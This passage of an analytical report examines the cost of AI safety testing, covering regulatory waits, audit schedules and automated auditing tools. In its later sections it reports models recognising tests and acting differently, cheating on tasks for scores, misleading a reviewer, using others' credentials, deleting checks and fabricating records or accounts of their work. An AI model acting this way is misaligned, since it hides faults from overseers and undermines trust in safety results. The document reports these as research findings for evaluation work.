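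This relief is valuable to a developer that releases often, because it removes a cost that recurs with every model and the wait for outside evaluators. But it also removes those evaluators from the releases where the developer's own judgement of similarity is the main safeguard.

The US government's framework concerns time more than money. Under an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. R&D World (2026) reports that the framework is voluntary and that the access period had been 90 days. Officials are to use a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to identify covered models, so small and cheap models fall outside the framework for now.

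Thirty days is long compared with the time between releases. One tracker that R&D World cites put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. If the government's access began only when the model was finished, each release could come a month late, which would cost Anthropic about $270 million by the earlier estimate. If the government's testers work with a near-final version while the developer completes its own tests, the delay could be close to zero, but the testers then face the same question that came up with o1.

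### Rules that run on a calendar

A check that falls due every few months costs the same however many models the developer releases. If P is the cost of each check, R the company's monthly revenue and T the number of months between checks, the share of revenue is

P / (R × T)

The formula does not include commercial lifetime. The table compares a check on each model with a check every six months, at $12 million per check.

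| Releases a year | Checking each model: yearly cost | Cost per model | Checking every six months: yearly cost | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $24 million | $12 million | $24 million | $12 million |
| 4 | $48 million | $12 million | $24 million | $6 million |
| 6 | $72 million | $12 million | $24 million | $4 million |

If every safety rule required assessments at fixed calendar intervals, shorter model lifetimes would not raise the cost share, and the argument's third premise would be false.

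Calendar checks can miss the whole period in which a model is the newest in its line, though. If that period lasts D days and checks come every N days, the chance of missing it is 1 − D/N, provided that the release date is unrelated to the check dates. The GPT-5 models were the newest for 65 days on average, and GPT-5.1 for only 28.

| Time between checks | Missed, if newest for 65 days | Missed, if newest for 28 days |
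|---|---|---|
| Three months | 29% | 69% |
| Six months | 64% | 85% |
| One year | 82% | 92% |

A yearly audit would miss most models during the weeks when they matter most. Auditors would arrive too late to prevent harm a model had already done, though they could review its records and many models would still be on sale. A developer that knew the audit date could also schedule a risky release for just after it.

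Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. These would have started in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Legislators dropped the requirement before the law passed.

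SB 53's remaining duty requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. They can propose a different schedule if it is reasonable. The duty doesn't depend on a model's release, so it can cover a model that the company uses heavily but never sells, such as Anthropic's Model 2. However, the summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use them to check a developer's claims.

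Anthropic's Risk Reports likewise cover the company more than any single model, so the August 2026 report could consider incidents that tests of one new model might have missed. Anthropic has also proposed that federal law require a risk report at least every six months, along with system cards for high-risk models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The proposal would apply to developers that train models above a computing threshold and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a developer with low sales only if its investors could clearly afford the work.

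A developer can review its safety reports on a schedule and also when a model changes. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Under the framework, OpenAI considers at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It also has to revise a report when further training changes what a model can do, or when a new integration raises the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a summary on a website about finance and technology. A developer can then catch slow changes through the scheduled reviews and sudden ones through the other triggers, if it recognises them.

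### Thresholds and permanent access

Company policies mostly tie safeguards to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High as an ability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as one that could open new and unprecedented routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, a model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

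Safeguards of this kind cost most for the model that first crosses a threshold. When OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it extended its monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools. Later models at the same level can reuse the system, so frequent releases divide its cost among more models.

A newer approach is to give outside evaluators permanent access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November 2026. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this.

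Evaluators with standing access don't have to negotiate it again for each model, and they can start before the model is finished. That could shorten the delay from outside testing more than any extra money would. Seeing partly trained versions would also help them judge whether results from one version still hold for the next. But whether they get access, and how much they see, still depends on the developer's goodwill.

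### Would a common wait make longer testing free?

A developer that tests for longer than its rivals falls behind them. If every developer had to wait, none would lose its position by testing during the wait. The two competing firms that Choi and colleagues describe would benefit most from such a rule, because each deploys too early although both would do better by waiting.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable frontier model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait, according to the Japanese report *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026). The wait is meant to prevent fully recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, and to give people time to study each new model.

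If testing takes t days and the wait lasts W days, testing delays the model's use in research by

max(0, t − W)

days beyond the delay that every developer has to accept. With a wait of 75 days, 60 days of testing would add nothing and 100 days would add 25. Without the rule, the developer would lose 60 and 100 days. The eight weeks of laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues would just fit within the shortest wait that Amodei proposes, although their analysis took another six months.

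The rule would therefore remove the penalty for testing a model before using it in research, up to the length of the wait, but not the penalty for testing before sale. Developers could still sell a model on the first day, so a company that held its model back for a laboratory trial would lose customers to one that did not. The testing window, which runs until release, would get longer only if the developer chose to lengthen it.

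The wait might help sales indirectly by slowing the arrival of successors. Opus models were the newest in their line for 74 days on average, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of that time. If the rule applied to every release, a developer that kept to the same schedule could rarely use its newest model to build the next one. It would have to work with older models or release less often, and each model would then have more time to earn back its safety costs. How much more time depends on how much more the newest model helps researchers than the one before it, which no developer has published.

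Several details could bring the penalty back. The wait would cover only models with much greater abilities, so a developer could split one large improvement into several small ones, much as it could under SB 53. A regulator could also extend the wait, and if bad results led to a longer wait for one developer alone, that developer would have a reason not to look for them. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this by requiring tests by the government or accredited third parties, and by placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

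Anthropic's practice fits the idea that waiting costs a developer more when it waits alone. Its trial wait is 14 days, during which it can still use models it considers safe for security and safety research. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, takes the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and short expert exercises, but too short for a laboratory trial.

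Other parts of his proposal would raise the cost of each model. He wants developers to assess risk when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. Authorities could also block a model that failed to meet the safety standard for its level of ability, which would put its developer in much the same position as a drug company.

Some critics think no waiting period would be long enough. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If he is right about the danger, 90 days of testing would at most show that the developer should not have built the model.

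For ordinary releases, a compulsory version of the 30 days in the June order would do more than Amodei's wait to lengthen testing. No American developer could reach the market sooner, or win customers from an American rival, by giving the government less time. Developers could keep selling their existing models during the wait. If they also kept working on the next model, they would lose the 30 days only once, because every later release would move back by the same month and the gaps between releases would not change. Foreign developers could still gain, since open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, and a month's wait would cut that lead by about a quarter.

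## What automation saves and what it leaves

A developer can reuse a sandbox or a training recipe, but it still has to test each new model and fix the problems that turn up. AI models now do part of that work. They write test scenarios, simulate users, grade the answers and, in experiments, train the faults out of other models. If they could do nearly all of it, the safety cost of each model would fall to little more than the cost of computing, and short commercial lifetimes would matter much less.

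### How one model tests another

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for testing how models behave. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. An audit with Petri has five steps:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. In one, the model receives private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing.
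2. An auditor, which is itself a language model, turns the seed into a scene. It writes the user's messages and invents tools and the results they return.
3. The target, the model under test, responds. The auditor reads the response and decides what to send next. It can also go back and try another approach.
4. A judge, a third model, reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user.
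5. People read some of the transcripts and rewrite seeds that produced unrealistic scenes.

In *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 seeds on each model with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per model. Three judges scored each transcript, for 1,086 scores per model. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need about 60 hours to read all 362.

The judge's scores can reduce the number of transcripts that staff have to read. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of finding hidden behaviour in models, ran 106 seeds three times on each model and kept only the 50 transcripts with the most worrying or bizarre behaviour. An AI agent read those transcripts, but a developer could give them to its staff instead, which would take about eight hours of reading. The staff would not see any bad transcript that the judge had scored as harmless.

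Petri covers many behaviours, while Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, examines one in depth, starting from its name or a one-sentence description. According to *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which builds on Bloom, the auditor works out what the behaviour consists of, invents varied situations likely to produce it, runs them with the target model and scores each transcript from 0 to 10. A developer that finds a new fault in one model can therefore build a test for it cheaply and run that test on every later model.

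Automated auditors also make it affordable to test models in long conversations. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. OpenAI still combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google still combines them with human red-teaming.

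### AI agents that make the repairs

Fixing the faults found in a new model adds to its cost. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could fix ten known faults, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but were not allowed to train on test questions or on answers from a stronger model.

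The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 53% but the geometric mean is zero, so agents had to make progress on every benchmark.

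For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults, and each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve or worsen their results.

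An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The agents also need chips to train the models, however.

The experiment closest to a real release used a weaker model to repair a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best brought the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That set had about 2,400 examples, whereas the training of Tülu 3, an open model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers. But the alignment score covers only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

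Agents could therefore make it much cheaper to repair faults that a test can already measure. But they have nothing to optimise when a fault is new or too rare to appear in a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the repairs last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a developer would have to repeat them for each point release and pay whatever the agents cost at the time.

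### When a shortened test pays for itself

Developers can also save money by testing models on fewer questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* reviews 119 papers and reports that, on several popular benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions can give nearly the same result as the full set. Some methods choose questions by their content or by how earlier models answered them. Others choose each question based on the model's answers so far, which reduces the number of questions but can take longer because each batch has to wait for the previous one to finish.

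Under the survey's formula, a test costs its building, its refreshing and one run for each model. Suppose a full test costs $100,000 per model and a shortened one $20,000, but the developer first has to spend $160,000 on choosing the questions and checking that they predict the full result. The number of models needed to break even is

K = cost of building / (full run − short run − refreshing per model)

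| Refreshing, per model | Saving per model | Models needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $80,000 | 2 |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | 4 |
| $80,000 | $0 | Never |

In the middle row, a developer that releases a model every two months breaks even after eight months, while one that releases a model every year breaks even after four years. Short model lifetimes therefore favour shortened tests, provided that the cost of refreshing the tests stays low. That cost may rise, because questions chosen using older models' answers can stop predicting the score on the full test when models become much more capable.

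Shortened tests are also poorly suited to measuring rare failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 60 harmful requests, its true failure rate is probably below 5%, but the same result on 300 requests lowers that limit to 1%. A short test can also rank two similar models in the wrong order. Developers should use short tests on partly trained versions and keep the full test for the final model, especially if it is near a safety threshold.

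### Models that recognise a test

An automated audit is a simulation, and a model that notices this may behave differently. OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that this evaluation awareness increases with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool results, artificial data and obstacles that look planted. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next, so developers have to keep making tests more realistic.

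Chinese models have the problem too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to near American levels within months.

A model that recognises a test does not always behave better in it. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 24% of the real ones.

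The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seemed to matter most. They respected the warnings 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 found an error in the more dangerous direction, with the model appearing safer than it may be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

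By one measure, test awareness has fallen. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 rarely voiced suspicion in their Petri audits. Yet when they showed a copy of the model one audit transcript and one real conversation, it picked the audit as the more realistic only 1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

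Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic by using more computing power. At each step, the auditor drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it, and after two rounds the copy picks the draft that looks most like real use. The table shows how often the target then rated the audit as more realistic than a real conversation.

| Target | Ordinary audit | Audit with revised drafts |
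|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Every target could still usually tell the difference, and for roughly the money the extra realism cost, an ordinary audit could run for up to 235 turns instead of 30. The longer ordinary audits also drew out more worrying behaviour, so a developer has to choose between finding more faults and being surer that a good result is real. Since a copy of the target helps shape the audit, the copy and the target could in principle collude, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of it.

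Evaluators can also start from real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that when OpenAI replayed the beginnings of anonymised conversations and let a new model continue them, the model suspected a test about as rarely as in ordinary use. OpenAI warns that a model can still recognise a replay when the simulated tool results are inconsistent.

Automated audits are still useful for finding faults. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which get a large computing budget to search for failures, caught models using other people's credentials, deleting checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. Staff can investigate specific failures. Evaluation awareness does more damage when an audit finds nothing, because the developer may treat that as a reason to release the model.

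### Testers with the same blind spots

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. The security company Gray Swan measured how often models pursue a better score instead of doing the task. It found rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. On peralice's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, a difference that a developer relying on Gray Swan's test would miss.

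People can also doubt an automated grader when it is right. peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected a fault in the grader, because Fable 5.2's account of its work looked innocent. A closer look at the code showed that the account was false.

A tester that is similar to the target model may also make the same mistakes. In the study by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 agents proposed the methods, an Opus 4.8 monitor approved their code, and Opus 4.8 later checked suspected cheating, confirming 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. None became a reported method. The count would not include any kind of cheating that Opus 4.8 does not recognise, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard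 to avoid detection.

Anthropic addresses this in Petri by using judges from three companies. If each judge independently misses 10% of bad transcripts, only 0.1% get past all three. If they all miss the same transcripts, 10% still get past. The true figure is probably between the two, and only human checks can establish it.

People have done such checks on a small scale. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge scoring one trait at a time agreed with their labels better than Petri's usual judge did, which scores every trait at once. They did not check their other measures against human labels.

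*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such errors could defeat automated safety research even if no model tried to sabotage it. Agents could produce convincing work with mistakes that neither they nor people notice, and a developer would then release a model with false confidence in its safety. Chen and colleagues reply that their agents worked only on faults with fixed benchmarks, where results depend less on anyone's judgement. That restriction makes their results more trustworthy but leaves the hardest safety questions to people.

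Comparing releases is also hard because developers replace their auditors as well as their models. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds that what an automated auditor elicits from a model can depend on the context the auditor receives. If a new model scores better under a new auditor, the developer has to rerun the old model under the new auditor to find out which change was responsible, and that would double the number of runs.

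### Work that keeps its own pace

Automation can do little to speed up the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues because cells would not grow any faster, though agents might shorten the months of analysis afterward. Testing simulated novices would be quicker, but someone would first have to run another human trial to show that they succeed and fail where real beginners do.

Staff also need time to decide what results mean. Brundage and colleagues want audits to automate their procedures wherever feasible, but note that interpreting many of the relevant details takes expert judgement. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each method because the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by rerunning them. Someone still has to read the papers on the methods that a developer intends to use.

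Staff time limits how much automation can save. The earlier guess for Anthropic's safety cost per model was about $9 million for running tests and $17 million for staff. If automation cut the cost of running tests to a tenth and left staff costs unchanged, the total would fall from $26 million to about $18 million, or by roughly 30%. If it halved staff time but more realistic audits tripled the cost of running tests, the total would rise to about $35 million, though the money would buy more testing.

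### Faster models as well as cheaper tests

Agents that repair models can also help build them. Chen and colleagues' agents read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model and tried to improve its score, and a developer can use the same loop to make a model better at coding. Automation may therefore both lower the per-model safety cost F and shorten the commercial lifetime L. The cost share, F / (r × L), falls only if F shrinks by a larger factor than lifetime revenue does. The first row of the table shows the starting point, and the others show possible effects of automation.

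| F | Revenue a month | Lifetime | Cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $400 million | 4 months | 3.1% |
| $25 million | $400 million | 3 months | 2.1% |
| $25 million | $400 million | 2 months | 3.1% |
| $40 million | $400 million | 2 months | 5.0% |
| $40 million | $800 million | 2 months | 2.5% |

In the third row, F and the lifetime both halve, so the share stays the same. In the fourth row, automation helps less with safety work than with model building, so the share rises. In the last row, monthly revenue doubles because the new models are better, and the share falls again.

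Automation can't reduce F below the cost of the work that agents can't do. Suppose agents can take over $30 million of the $50 million, and the other $20 million pays for people and laboratory work. If agents do their part for a third of the price, F falls to $30 million, and the share rises once the lifetime drops below 2.4 months. If they do it for nothing, F is still $20 million, and the threshold is 1.6 months. For any shorter lifetime, only higher monthly revenue or less work by people could stop the share from rising.

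Chen and colleagues expect alignment research to speed up less than capabilities research. Capability gains are usually easier to measure, while some of the hardest safety faults may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many such runs to detect them reliably. If they are right, automation would shorten models' lifetimes faster than it cut F.

Most of what outsiders know about how AI developers use AI in their own research comes from the developers. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, two of the three researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the experiment used Anthropic's models and auditing tool. The result shows that a model can do one narrow piece of the work on its successor, but it does not show how much of Anthropic's research Claude does or how much time that saves.

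METR's outside estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff and computing power. Model lifetimes need not shrink in proportion to research speed. Fable 5.1 was the newest model in its line for 18% less time than Fable 5. If those periods stand in for commercial lifetimes and monthly revenue was the same, safety took a smaller share of Fable 5.1's revenue only if its safety costs were more than 18% lower. Anthropic has published neither figure.

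The days that staff spend reading the results after the last test delay a model's release, and this delay takes up a larger share of the model's earning time as that time shrinks. The pressure to skip the reading therefore grows even if the tests are free.

A developer whose agents halve the time needed to build a model doesn't have to release it sooner. If it kept the four-month lifetime in the table's first row and F fell to $25 million, its cost share would halve to 1.6%, and it would have two extra months for people to study each model. But each time it would give up two months of sales of a better model, and a rival with similar agents could use those months to take its customers.
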